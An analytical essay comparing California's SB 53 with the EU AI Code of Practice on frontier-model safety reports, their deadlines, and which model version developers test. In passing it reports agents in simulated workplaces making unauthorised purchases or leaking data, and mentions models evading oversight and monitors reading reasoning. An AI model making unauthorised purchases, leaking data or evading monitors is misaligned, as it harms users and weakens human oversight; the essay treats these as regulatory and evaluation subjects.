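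SB 53 moved quickly through its last stage. CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025), a transcript of the 11 September hearing, records the committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, saying that the bill had returned because the Assembly had "substantially amended" it since July. She allowed each side two witnesses, with two minutes each. The committee warned in its analysis that some groups might not have had time to update their positions. It approved the bill 12 to 1, and the Assembly passed it 59 to 7 the next day, a week after the last amendments. The Senate then agreed to the Assembly's changes 29 to 8, in a vote that LegiScan dates to both 12 and 13 September.

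### Did late system cards cause the law?

Releases without model cards may have prompted SB 53's reporting duties. Wiener added these duties in July 2025, little more than three months after Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, and the bill required a report no later than deployment. The September amendments kept this deadline but removed the more demanding rules on the report's content.

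Thomas Woodside, a co-founder of the Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors, was among the experts who said in April that Google's Gemini card contained too little. His interest in the subject predated that dispute. He had co-written a 2024 paper on responsible reporting by AI developers, which Bommasani and colleagues cite. In their letter supporting SB 53, the Secure AI Project and its allies did not complain that anyone had published late, but argued that companies were managing serious risks without any duty to inform the public.

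The California Legislature came closest to complaining about the disputes in the law's findings, where it wrote that not all developers were reporting consistently and sufficiently, and that mandatory reporting was needed for "timely and accurate information". Legislators added this after the July hearing. At the time of the hearing, the findings said only that developers had voluntarily committed to releasing the results of their risk assessments. The timing fits xAI, which had released Grok 4 in July without a safety report. But the finding names no company, and "consistent and sufficient" reads more naturally as a complaint about thin or uneven reports than about late ones. In another finding, the Legislature stated its reasons more directly, citing the working group's report and hearing testimony as evidence of advances in AI that could pose catastrophic risks, which the law was meant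 to address.

Judging by how it discussed them, the working group was not reacting to late cards either. Its draft report, which already had a section on transparency, is dated 18 March 2025, a week before Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro. The final version cites Google's card as evidence of risk, because Google had disclosed that the model passed an early warning threshold for cyberattacks. It also quotes a passage in which OpenAI refers back to its system card for deep research. Both cards came out weeks after the products they described, but Bommasani and colleagues mention neither delay when discussing them.

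In July, the committee used the same two quotations to argue that developers should have to disclose their capability thresholds. The Gemini card therefore influenced the drafting of SB 53 through what Google eventually put in it. Legislators then removed most of the threshold disclosures that the card had helped inspire.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection does not seem to have considered lateness a serious problem. It wrote in July that developers typically publish model cards at deployment, and complained instead that the cards varied widely in detail, which could make some models look safer than others. Its proposed scale of penalties gave late publication as an example of the mildest kind of violation. A developer that unknowingly missed the deadline could have avoided a first penalty by publishing within 30 days of a notice from the Attorney General. A deliberate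 delay would have fallen into a higher category, but late publication is still an odd example of a mild violation for a committee trying to prevent a repeat of the Gemini release.

SB 1047 is the best evidence that the demand for disclosure preceded the disputes of 2025, because Wiener had already tried in 2024 to give the public access to developers' safety records. The disputes could still have influenced the details of SB 53. Under SB 1047, as the committee describes it, developers would have assessed a model before deployment and kept the results, while SB 53 makes them publish a report with each release. The disputes may have made that duty seem more urgent, and they gave legislators a reason to doubt that voluntary reporting would last. Anthropic likewise warned in its letter that competition could lead developers to "dial back" their disclosures. But even if Google had published a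 full card on 25 March, Wiener would probably still have added reporting duties in July, because he had a vetoed bill to replace and a report from the governor's experts that recommended such duties.

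## What the EU code requires and who sees it

The overdue system cards of 2025 influenced the EU's code of practice even less than they influenced SB 53. The code's drafters had already proposed a safety report for each of the most capable models in November 2024, four months before Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### Who wrote the safety and security chapter

The AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024 and called for the code to be ready by 2 May 2025. The AI Office appointed 13 outside experts as chairs and vice-chairs to draft it. *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2025) says the office selected them for their expertise, experience and independence, which included having no financial interests. Nine of the 13 led the work on the safety and security chapter, with Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake as chairs. Another,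 Rishi Bommasani, worked on the transparency and copyright rules. He also co-wrote the report by Newsom's working group, so at least one person advised on both the EU's and California's rules.

The experts received outside input through a public consultation, which had drawn 427 submissions by September 2024, and through meetings and surveys. The AI Office launched a plenary with nearly 1,000 participants on 30 September, and AI providers had a separate workshop on 23 October, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *First draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The experts presented their first draft on 14 November. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025) dates the second draft to 19 December and the third to 11 March 2025. The first draft drew 354 survey responses and the second drew 336. The final text was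 published on 10 July, almost ten weeks after the deadline in the Act.

### Did the disputes produce the Model Report?

The Model Report was in all three drafts, though the experts called it a "Safety and Security Report" in the first. The Decoder's *EU AI office proposes external testing for large-scale models in first draft* describes it as a document for each model that contains risk analyses from before and after the developer added safeguards, an assessment of how well the safeguards worked, and the results of internal or external tests. The law firm DLA Piper (2024) adds that the report was supposed to be the basis for any decision to develop or deploy the model.

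The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from December 2024, renamed it the Safety and Security Model Report and settled much of its content. Signatories would report the results of their risk assessments, compare the risk with and without safeguards, explain why they had decided to release the model, and include reports from outside assessors. They would send all this to the AI Office by the time the model went on the market. The third draft kept the Model Report and appeared 14 days before Gemini 2.5 Pro. OpenAI released deep research without a system card earlier, in February 2025, but still after the second draft, so the disputes cannot have produced the Model Report.

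They could still have influenced the final text, since the experts accepted comments on the third draft until 30 March, five days after Google's release. Any influence would most likely show in the rule on publication, because Google's critics were complaining about what the public could not see. Under the second draft, signatories would have published at least their frameworks and Model Reports, or similar documents such as system cards, with sensitive details removed. The experts suggested a target of five days after a model's release. These terms were already a concession to providers, who had objected that publishing Model Reports was too burdensome and went beyond the AI Act.

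By March 2025 the experts had weakened the duty further, so that signatories would publish information only "where necessary" for assessing and mitigating systemic risks. They kept that condition rather than restoring the firmer rule, even after more than three months of public complaints about Google. The chapter's chairs and vice-chairs issued a statement when the final version came out. The statement, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, mentions Gemini 2.5 Pro once, as an example of the models that the EU's rules on systemic risk would cover.

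### What goes into a Model Report

Under Commitment 7 of the final chapter, signatories create a Model Report before they place a model on the market. Its contents depend on which risks the signatory has to assess. Samwald and colleagues list four that every signatory must consider:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents;
- loss of human control over a model;
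- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk doesn't mention manipulation. The EU's cyberattack category is also broader than California's, since it includes making attacks much easier for malicious people. A model that helped a human hacker shut down a power grid would probably count under the code, but SB 53 seems to leave it out.

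Under Measure 7.1, the signatory starts the Model Report by describing the model's architecture, training, abilities and tendencies, and how these differ from those of its other models. It explains how people use the model, including any use in developing or evaluating other models. It also describes each version that it offers or uses and how their risks and safeguards differ, so Anthropic would have to cover each configuration in a release like Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The signatory states how it wants the model to behave, including which requests the model should refuse, and provides the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a user types anything.

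Measure 7.2 requires the signatory to justify in detail why the risks are acceptable and how much margin for error it has allowed. The signatory must also name the foreseeable conditions under which this justification would no longer hold, and explain how it decided to go ahead, including whether outsiders had any influence on the decision. Larkfield's one sentence, "Lark 2 does not reach the biology threshold", would fall well short. The company would have to explain why a gap of 12 points was large enough, and it ought to admit that its conclusion would fail if someone found a way around the refusals.

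Measure 7.3 covers risk analysis and mitigation. Signatories must provide all evaluation results relevant to understanding the systemic risks. They must describe the tasks, how they ran and scored them, how they elicited the model's abilities, and, where applicable, how the scores compare with human scores. They must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more if the AI Office asks.

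The random samples would probably have exposed the problem with Larkfield's test. Lark 2 refused 50 of the 200 questions, so an official reading five random samples would have about a 77% chance of seeing at least one refusal, calculated as 1 − (150 × 149 × 148 × 147 × 146) / (200 × 199 × 198 × 197 × 196). After reading that Larkfield scored refusals as wrong answers, the official could ask for the other 195 responses.

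Signatories also describe the access and other resources they gave their own testers and outside evaluators, or arrange for the outside evaluators to report this to the AI Office directly. California's legislators removed a similar clause on evaluators' access from SB 53. The rest of Measure 7.3 covers safeguards and their limitations, security, and the signatory's plans for developing the model over the next six months.

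Measure 7.4 requires signatories to include any available reports from independent evaluators and security reviewers, as far as confidentiality allows. If no independent evaluator tested the model, the signatory must show that the code permitted this. If one did, the signatory must explain why it chose that evaluator. Measure 7.5 also requires signatories to report anything the AI Office needs to know about wider changes in risk, such as a new training technique or a model whose reasoning has become harder for humans to read. Small and mid-sized companies may give less detail throughout.

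In the first draft, the experts wanted the Model Report to match the document that the company used internally when it decided to release the model, but this useful requirement was later dropped. Some respondents had called it onerous and warned that it could backfire, for example if legal departments began to insist on strict approval before staff could research systemic risks. That worry is reasonable, but without the requirement a company can decide first and write up its reasons for the regulator afterwards. The final chapter partly makes up for this by requiring signatories to keep track of their key decisions about risk and show them to the AI Office on request.

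### Who gets to read it

Signatories send the full Model Report to the AI Office, normally by the time the model is on the market. They leave out only what national security laws require them to remove, and the office must respect the confidentiality rules in Article 78 of the AI Act.

How much this helps depends on whether the AI Office has enough people who can judge a biology evaluation or a security review. In their statement, the nine experts behind the chapter praised the office's staff but said there were too few of them. They backed a proposal to expand its AI safety unit to 100 people and the whole team implementing the Act to 200. They also urged the European Commission to copy the UK AI Security Institute, which recruits technical experts directly and pays them far more than governments usually do.

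The public is entitled to much less. Measure 10.2 requires signatories to publish a summary of the Model Report only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". The summary must describe the risk assessment results and the safeguards at a high level. Signatories may leave out details that would make safeguards less effective or reveal sensitive commercial information.

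Samwald and colleagues do not explain when publication is "necessary", so each signatory will have to make the first judgement. A company could argue, with some support in the wording, that it almost never is, because the AI Office already has the full report. A broader reading is more convincing, because the narrow one would leave the measure with hardly any effect and the experts' reasons for the measure favour wider publication. In the second draft, they wanted disclosure to help outside researchers understand and reduce systemic risks, since the science of assessing them was so young. In the final chapter, they also tell signatories to interpret every measure in light of the aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risk.

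Signatories never have to publish a summary for a model that counts as "similarly safe or safer" than an existing one, which the code calls a safe reference model. For each risk, the new model must meet three conditions:

- the signatory foresees no materially different way in which the model could cause harm;
- the model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from small gains that do not materially increase the risk;
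- the signatory knows of no other difference that would be likely to increase the risk materially, and has no other good reason to think that the risk is greater.

Developers' most capable new models will rarely qualify, because they usually score higher than their predecessors. The exemption matters more for releases like Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic judged to be no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5. A reference model must either have gone through the code's full risk assessment or have been on the market before the chapter came out in July 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro meets the second condition, so Google could use it as a reference model and publish nothing about a similar successor, provided that the company had no reasonable grounds to think the reference model's risks were unacceptable.

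SB 53 requires every frontier developer to publish a transparency report, whether or not anyone considers publication necessary, but even a large developer can keep the report short. The EU gets far more information and may share none of it with the public. If a company is under both laws, the public will at least see its California report. The public depends entirely on the EU's conditional publication rule for models that are large enough for the EU's rules but too small for SB 53.

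If the code had applied in March 2025 and Google had signed it, the AI Office would have received the test results for Gemini 2.5 Pro and an account of who had tested it. The journalists and UK lawmakers who were asking for the same information could still have received nothing. The code therefore lets the AI Office examine a company's safety case but does little to help the public do so.

### Who has signed, and what the others must do

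Newswav's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* reported about 26 signatories at the start of August 2025. By September 2026, the European Commission listed 21, plus xAI. The list still included all the well-known companies that Newswav had named.

Far fewer than 21 companies are likely to send Model Reports, because the safety and security chapter matters only to providers of models with systemic risk. The European Commission treats signing it as optional for providers that are not developing or planning such a model. The nine experts wrote the chapter assuming that only 5 to 15 providers would fall under the systemic risk rules. They warned that the threshold of 10^25 operations could soon cover hundreds of models and asked the Commission to keep the rules focused on the most advanced ones.

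xAI announced on 31 July 2025 that it would sign the safety and security chapter, as Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) reports. It did not sign the chapters on transparency and copyright, so it has to show in some other way that it meets the AI Act's duties on those subjects. For safety reporting, its position is the same as that of a full signatory. xAI had released Grok 4 that same month without a safety report, so the chapter it chose was the one that asked it to change the most.

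Meta refused to sign any of the code and was still missing from the Commission's list of signatories in September 2026. It claimed the code restricts innovation and said "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI", according to Newswav. Google signed but had similar concerns about how the EU's rules would affect innovation.

Article 55 still applies to Meta if it offers a model with systemic risk in the EU. The company doesn't have to send a Model Report, but it must show that it complies in some other way. Under Article 53, it must also keep technical documentation and give it to the AI Office on request. That article exempts some open-source models, but not those with systemic risk. The main practical difference is that a signatory submits its safety case without being asked when it releases a model, while the office may have to ask a non-signatory for one. The office began sending providers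 formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

Signatories also tend to disclose more to the public. In the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers out of 100 on how much they disclose, companies that had signed the code scored 11.2 points higher on average than those that had not. The index nevertheless judges that the code had had little effect so far. That caution seems right, because the code was only months old and companies that already disclosed a lot had less to lose by signing it, which alone could explain the gap. The index also measures public disclosure, so a Model Report that only the AI Office could read would not raise a company's score, however good it was.

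## When a report is due

Google published its first safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro three weeks after releasing the model. This didn't clearly break a promise, because none of Google's promises had a deadline. SB 53 requires developers to publish the transparency report "before, or concurrently with" deployment. A developer can comply by posting the report and the model at the same moment, which gives nobody outside the company time to read the report before people start using the model.

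How strict this deadline is depends on what counts as deploying a model and how much a developer can change a model before having to publish a new report.

### What counts as deployment

Under SB 53, a developer deploys a frontier model when it lets a third party use, modify or copy the model, or combine it with other software. The definition does not require a public release, payment or a full launch, so giving one outside customer access would count. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) accordingly describes the report as due before or when the developer makes the model available to a third party.

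The definition excludes access given to a third party "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating the frontier model". Without this exception, a developer would have to publish its report before sending an unfinished model to a third-party evaluator, even though the report is supposed to summarise the results of that evaluation.

A developer might try to stretch this exception to cover previews, since almost every company that releases one hopes to learn from it. Google, for example, said it had released Gemini 2.5 Pro early to gather feedback. But the word "primary" limits this argument. If Larkfield gives Lark 2 to 50 biologists who have agreed to report its mistakes, the main purpose is plainly evaluation. If it puts the same model in a free app and labels it a preview, some users will send feedback, but most will just use the model. A preview for a few hundred paying businesses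 that have agreed to fill in surveys is harder to classify. The statute has no test for the primary purpose, so the developer will make the first judgement.

Limited releases usually count as deployment. If a trusted partner uses Claude Mythos 5 to find flaws in the partner's own software, Anthropic has deployed the model, even though the public cannot use it.

xAI also plans for limited releases. In the framework that took effect on 30 June 2026, xAI (2026) wrote that it may offer a model's full functionality only to trusted parties, partners and government agencies. It also wrote that it evaluates models before "wider deployment" and makes this a precondition for public release. On those words alone, xAI could give a model to a partner before finishing the evaluations, but SB 53 would require a summary of their results as soon as the partner could use the model.

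Using a model only inside the company does not count as deploying it, so the developer never owes the public a report on it, however capable the model is. If the developer releases the model after six months of internal use, the report is due at release. The state gets some information earlier. A large frontier developer must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it sets and explains to the office in writing. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page directs developers to submit these summaries through the California Cybersecurity Integration Center. The Legislature exempted the summaries from the state's public records law, so journalists cannot obtain them with a records request.

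Large developers must also describe in their frameworks how they review risk assessments before using a model extensively internally. xAI (2025) wrote in an earlier framework that it would review risks such as models evading oversight before an "extensive rollout" within the company. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it uses to comply with SB 53, covers internal use only "in some cases", for risks from models evading oversight.

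### When a changed model needs a new report

SB 53 requires large developers to describe in their frameworks how they determine when a model has changed enough to need a new report. The law does not define "substantially modified", and Inside Global Tech's *California Governor Signs Landmark AI Safety Legislation* (2025) describes this requirement as a duty to define the phrase.

Neither OpenAI nor xAI defines it in the frameworks they had in force in mid-2026. OpenAI (2026) published its framework on 28 May, almost five months after SB 53 took effect. The company promises to update its report on a model if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the basis for accepting the model's risks "has been materially undermined". Its examples include a serious incident and further training that materially changes what the model can do.

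This promise could serve as a test for when SB 53 requires a new report, because OpenAI treats the EU's Model Report and California's transparency report as the same document. But OpenAI limits the promise to models subject to the EU AI Act, and the promise depends on whether the risks are still acceptable. SB 53 would require a new report for a model that had changed a great deal, even if its risks stayed acceptable.

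xAI's framework of June 2026 lists events that may lead the company to run a smaller evaluation and decide whether its report needs an update. They include the release of an updated model, a serious incident, and new uses that materially increase risk. The list is close to one in OpenAI's framework, in places word for word. Both lists tell the company when to consider an update, but they don't say how large a change would require one. In its previous framework, dated two days before SB 53 took effect, xAI had said only that it might share benchmark results "upon new major releases", without explaining what made a release major.

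OpenAI states that its document is its framework under SB 53, so the omission appears not to comply with the statute. The company's best defence is that the law requires a developer to describe only how it "approaches" the question, and that a list of events to watch for is an approach. That defence is weak because a reader of the framework could not predict whether a given update would lead to a new report.

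Anthropic wrote a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, for SB 53. When it announced the framework in December 2025, it also called for a federal law requiring developers to update a system card if they "substantially modified" the model. It did not explain the phrase in the announcement.

The missing definitions fit a wider pattern. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that five leading companies had published fuller frameworks as the US and EU deadlines approached, but that the frameworks had "weak teeth" and sometimes lacked numerical thresholds.

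A usable definition would not be hard to write. For example, Larkfield could promise a new report whenever further training raised the model's biology score by 10 points or the company weakened a safeguard. Outsiders could then complain if Larkfield broke the promise.

SB 53 has two further gaps. Smaller frontier developers must also report on substantially modified models, but they don't have to write a framework, so nobody has to define "substantially modified" for them. A large developer has 30 days after changing its framework to publish the new version with a justification. It could loosen its definition, release a heavily modified model without a report, and publish the new definition up to a month later.

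### The code's deadlines

Under the EU code, signatories must give the AI Office access to the Model Report by the time they place the model on the market. Article 3 of the AI Act defines placing a model on the market as first supplying it for distribution or use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not the provider charges for it. As in California, a model that a developer uses only internally does not trigger the deadline.

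The code is more flexible than SB 53 about late reports. Measure 7.7 allows a signatory to send the report up to 15 business days (about three weeks) late if the AI Office considers that the signatory is acting in good faith and the signatory sends an interim report without delay.

The interim report must explain why the risks are acceptable and describe any wider changes in risk, but it can leave out the evaluation results and the samples of the model's answers. Larkfield would have to explain at once why a 12-point gap was a large enough margin. It could wait another three weeks, by which time the model would be in use, to send the samples that might reveal the 50 refusals.

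The delay is still reasonable, because it applies only to the report. Measure 1.2 requires signatories to finish a full risk assessment before they place the model on the market, so a company cannot use the extra days to complete its testing. A full Model Report also takes far more work than the summaries SB 53 requires, which is partly why California can require its report on release day.

Some of the EU's deadlines fall before a model's release. The law firm BCLP notes in *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that providers must notify the AI Office without delay of a model with systemic risk. A signatory must confirm its framework within four weeks of that notification and at least two weeks before the model goes on the market. It must give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming the framework. SB 53 has no such deadline before a release.

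The rules on updates also differ. SB 53 requires a new report only if the developer deploys a substantially modified model. Measure 7.6 of the code requires a signatory to update its Model Report whenever it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the risks has been materially undermined, even if the model has not changed. If someone published a reliable jailbreak for Lark 2, Larkfield would have to update its Model Report, because the report's conclusion about biology depended on the model's refusals, but SB 53 would not require a new report.

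The code also gives examples of changes that can require an update, including further training, access to additional tools, and more computing power for each answer. SB 53, by contrast, leaves open whether adding tools counts as modifying a model. A Californian developer that connected an existing model to laboratory software could argue that it had modified only the product.

If a signatory deliberately changes a model in a way that calls for an update, it must complete a new risk assessment and update the report before it puts the changed model on the market. If something else calls for an update, it has a "reasonable amount of time". It must give the AI Office the updated report within five business days of confirming it, although the 15-day delay is also available for updates. Each update must include a changelog that explains what changed and why.

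For its most capable models, a signatory must also send an updated report at least every six months. It can skip this update if any of the following applies:

- the model's capabilities, tendencies and access to tools and other resources have not changed since the last report;
- the signatory will put a more capable model on the market in less than a month;
- the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model for every risk.

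OpenAI's version of this rule is looser. In its framework, OpenAI promises to "determine whether to update" the report every six months, and says no update is needed if the model's capabilities have not "materially" changed. The code has no such qualification, and it also covers changes in the model's tendencies and in what the model has access to. xAI promises a full risk assessment at least once a year, but the code requires one with each six-monthly update. Both companies could still do everything the code requires, but they promise less in their frameworks.

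### Gemini 2.5 Pro under the current rules

Applying these rules to Google's dates in 2025 means assuming that both rules were in force, that Google had already signed the code, as it later did, and that it offered the model in the EU from 25 March. In reality, the EU duties began in August 2025 and SB 53 took effect in January 2026, so Google broke neither.

The most doubtful assumption is that Google trained Gemini 2.5 Pro with more than 10^26 operations. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported in October that outside analysts thought only a few models had passed this threshold, including some from OpenAI and xAI, and that other major labs would probably pass it soon. This suggests that Gemini 2.5 Pro may have been below it. The EU's threshold is one-tenth as high, and the experts behind the safety and security chapter named Gemini 2.5 Pro as an example of a model the EU rules would cover.

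| Date in 2025 | What Google did | Under SB 53 | Under the EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 March | – | No deadline | Last day to confirm the framework |
| 25 March | Released the "experimental" version | Transparency report due | Risk assessment must be complete; Model Report or interim report due |
| 15 April | – | Report 21 days late | Last day for a delayed Model Report |
| 16 April | Published its first model card | Report 22 days late and incomplete | Public card has no effect on the deadline |
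| 28 April | Added details of dangerous-capability tests | Missing results supplied 34 days late, at the earliest | No deadline |
| 17 June | Made the model generally available | New report due if this version was substantially modified | Updated Model Report due first if Google had changed the model enough to undermine its safety case |

If the assumption about computing power holds, Google would have broken SB 53 on the day of the release. The 16 April card would not have ended the violation, because a large developer must summarise the results of its risk assessments and Google gave no results for its dangerous-capability tests. The 28 April update may have been enough. The 9 May version, which explained how Google interpreted the results, is more likely to have been enough, and it came 45 days after the release.

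Google's "experimental" label would not have helped it much under SB 53, because a company that gives a model to hundreds of millions of people would struggle to show that the model's primary purpose is development or evaluation. A better defence would have been that the model was below the threshold. If that were true, SB 53 would not have required Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best-known late report of 2025.

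The result under the EU code is less clear. Fifteen business days from 25 March ended on 15 April, the day before Google published its first card, but the public card is separate from the Model Report, which Google could have sent to the AI Office in full and on time. Google could probably have met the deadline if it had finished its tests before the release, as it suggested in the card. Releasing the model before finishing them would have broken the code. Kevin Bankston could not tell in April 2025 whether Google had finished its testing. He would not have known under the code either, though the AI Office would have been in a good position to find out.

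### Publication times in 2026

OpenAI states in its framework that it publishes details of its risk assessments when a model launches, and Anthropic said in December 2025 that it releases system cards at launch. It is hard to check whether companies do this, because SB 53 requires a transparency report to include the model's release date but not the date the developer published the report.

Google keeps the most useful public list of dates. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page gives these for some of its 2026 models:

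| Model | Date of the card |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 February |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 19 May |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 21 July |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 13 August |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2 September |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13 October |

The page labels these dates as updates, so a card may have first appeared earlier. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, it gives 27 June 2025, ten weeks after Google published the first card. The page does not give release dates to compare these dates with.

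Bankston feared in 2025 that Google would publish results only once per model family, but the list now includes a separate card for each of these Flash models. The list has no card for Gemini 2.0 Pro, and according to a footnote, Google released that model "as an experimental model only". That would not be a good enough reason to skip the report for a new model above California's threshold.

For other companies, some of the evidence comes from people who track changes to web pages. One such tracker, ConductAtlas (2026), found that OpenAI's framework page linked to a "Safety overview" of GPT-6 Astra by 4 September. The document therefore existed by then, but the link doesn't establish whether OpenAI published it on release day.

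Developers also revise their reports after publishing them. ConductAtlas recorded that Anthropic added a changelog to its system card for Claude Sonnet 5, listing a 10 July change to the section on BrowseComp, which tests how well models find information on the web. The code requires a changelog when a signatory updates its Model Report, but SB 53 does not require one for a transparency report. Without a changelog or an archived copy, later readers cannot tell whether a result was in the card on release day.

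No case in 2026 seems as clear as Gemini 2.5 Pro. The closest may be Meta's Muse Spark. AllMind's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI*, a brief news summary, says Meta "will issue" a safety report for the model, which could mean the report came after the launch. But CalcSnippets' *Meta’s Advanced AI Scaling Framework Is a Sign That Frontier Labs Are* dates Meta's announcement to 8 April and says the framework appeared alongside the report. Neither account establishes whether the report came out after the model, so this is poor evidence of a missed deadline.

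In the best-known accusation under SB 53, a watchdog group claimed in February 2026 that OpenAI had violated the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI disputes the claim, which was not about a late report. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI had published a safety report for the model and that the dispute was partly about its contents.

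## Which version of the model was tested

A report published on release day can still describe a different model from the one released. Larkfield would have done this with Lark 2, whose 48% score on the biology test came from a checkpoint six weeks older than the released model. In 2025, critics made similar complaints about real companies, especially OpenAI.

### How the two versions can differ

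Developers often test an earlier checkpoint because careful evaluations take time. The EU Code of Practice describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. A developer that tested only the finished model would have to delay its release by about four weeks, so it makes sense to start testing during training.

A developer can also test a model with all, some or none of its safeguards. Some safeguards are part of the model, such as its training to refuse dangerous requests, and others are separate programs that monitor its inputs and outputs. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic made "helpful-only" versions, which lack the refusal training and the other safeguards.

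Instructions and tools can change a test result even when the model stays the same. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that in simulated workplaces, the older GPT-5.6 Sol caused unwanted outcomes, such as unauthorised purchases or leaked data, at a rate of 18.8%. The rate fell to 8.0% when OpenAI gave the model a written policy on when to ask for the user's approval. The way a product runs the model can also affect results. According to xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), customers can deploy that model in two modes, one of which uses a single agent, and a result from one mode may not hold in the other.

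The last common difference is computing time. Many recent models do better if they can reason for longer before answering, so a developer can raise a score by using more computing time on each question than its customers will.

Some of these differences make a test better, and none is a fault in itself. If a developer wants to show that a model is below a capability threshold, it should test a version at least as capable as what a determined user could get from the released one. Switching off refusals or adding computing time then strengthens the claim. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra with its written reasoning turned off, a setting it has no plans to offer, to learn how much the model could do without producing reasoning that monitors could read. But a developer that wants to show its safeguards work has to test the safeguards users will face.

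To interpret a score, a reader needs to know which checkpoint the developer tested and what changed afterwards, which safeguards were on, what tools and instructions the model had, and how much computing time it could use. The model's name is not enough to identify the version tested. In May 2025, Google added a footnote to its Gemini card explaining that the model it had previously called "Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview" was the March version, because a new version from May had almost the same name.

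Most published results come without these details. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 100,000 results for 5,816 models, on benchmarks of all kinds. At least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the wording of the prompt or the limit on the answer's length, was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and scoring rule. Where the study could pair developers' results with outsiders' results, outsiders had reported 16.6% of these settings and developers 0.0%.

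### The two versions of o3

OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024 and released it the following April. It said in December that o3 had solved 25.2% of the problems in FrontierMath, at a time when most rival models scored around 2% (SiliconANGLE, 2024). Epoch, which runs the benchmark, then tested the released model and got about 10%, a result that TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3* dates to 18 April.

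According to a TechCrunch article that BusinessGhana republished, Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used a stronger set-up or more computing time, and pointed out that the benchmark had grown from 180 problems to 290. The new problems probably don't explain the whole gap. A score of 10% on 290 problems means 29 solved. If the larger set included the original 180, and all 29 solved problems were among them, the released model would have solved 16% of the original set, still far below 25.2%.

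The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that runs the ARC-AGI reasoning benchmarks, offers a cleaner comparison because it tested both versions itself. Its *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that the December preview scored 76% on the first of these benchmarks with limited computing power and 88% without those limits. The higher score used 172 times as much computing power, according to the foundation's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*. The released model scored 41% on its low reasoning setting and 53% on medium.

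On the high setting, the released model answered only 37 of the 100 tasks, but it got 82% of those right. ARC Prize kept this figure off its leaderboard because the tasks the model finished first tended to be easier. A reader comparing 82% with the preview's 88% could have wrongly concluded that the two versions were about equally good.

OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize that the model it released was different from the preview, with less computing time available and extra tuning for chat and other products. OpenAI had trained the preview on 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset, but did not train the released model on it directly. Candid.Technology reports that Wenda Zhou, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, said the company had made the model faster and more cost-efficient, so its benchmark results might differ from those in December.

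This is a good explanation of why the scores fell. OpenAI had said in December that the FrontierMath result depended on heavy use of computing power, so its original claim was probably true of the model it had tested. But it then sold a weaker model under the same name, so a customer who remembered the 25.2% score in April would have expected too much.

Testing a version with more computing power than the released model usually wouldn't undermine a safety claim, because if that version stays below a threshold, the released model should too. But a version that is stronger overall can still be weaker in an important way. The o3 preview could read only text, while the released model could also read images. The preview might therefore have done worse on the questions with images in OpenAI's virology test.

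Meta had a similar dispute over Llama 4 in April 2025, when it promoted benchmark scores from a version that developers could not get.

### Safety tests on earlier checkpoints

The same month, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI sometimes ran safety tests on earlier checkpoints instead of the models it released. A former member of OpenAI's technical staff called it "bad practice to release a model which is different" from the one evaluated, as quoted by Outsource Accelerator. OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models, according to The Decoder.

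OpenAI had given a fuller answer in its system card for o1, an earlier reasoning model. The card's *Scope of testing* passage names the two checkpoints behind the results, "o1-near-final-checkpoint" and "o1-dec5-release". OpenAI wrote that the later one was better at following instructions and formats, that both came from the same base model, and that it judged the earlier frontier tests still applicable. It also warned that the production model's figures might vary slightly.

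This is much better than saying nothing, because it tells readers that there were two versions and what kind of training came between them. The weak point is the judgement that the change was too small to matter. Better instruction-following might well help a model through a long laboratory protocol, and a little training in when to refuse moved Lark 2's score by 16 points. A developer could settle most doubts by running a few cheap tests on both versions and publishing both sets of scores.

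The former employee's rule is too strict if it requires every test to use the final model. That would discourage developers from testing early, when they can still fix what they find. A more reasonable rule would let a developer run slow, expensive tests on a checkpoint, as long as it also ran quick tests on the final model and repeated the slow ones if the scores had changed.

The Financial Times story also included the complaint that OpenAI had promised to test versions of its models fine-tuned to bring out dangerous abilities, but had done so only for older and less capable models. I'd give this complaint more weight than the first if the aim is to catch dangerous models.

 

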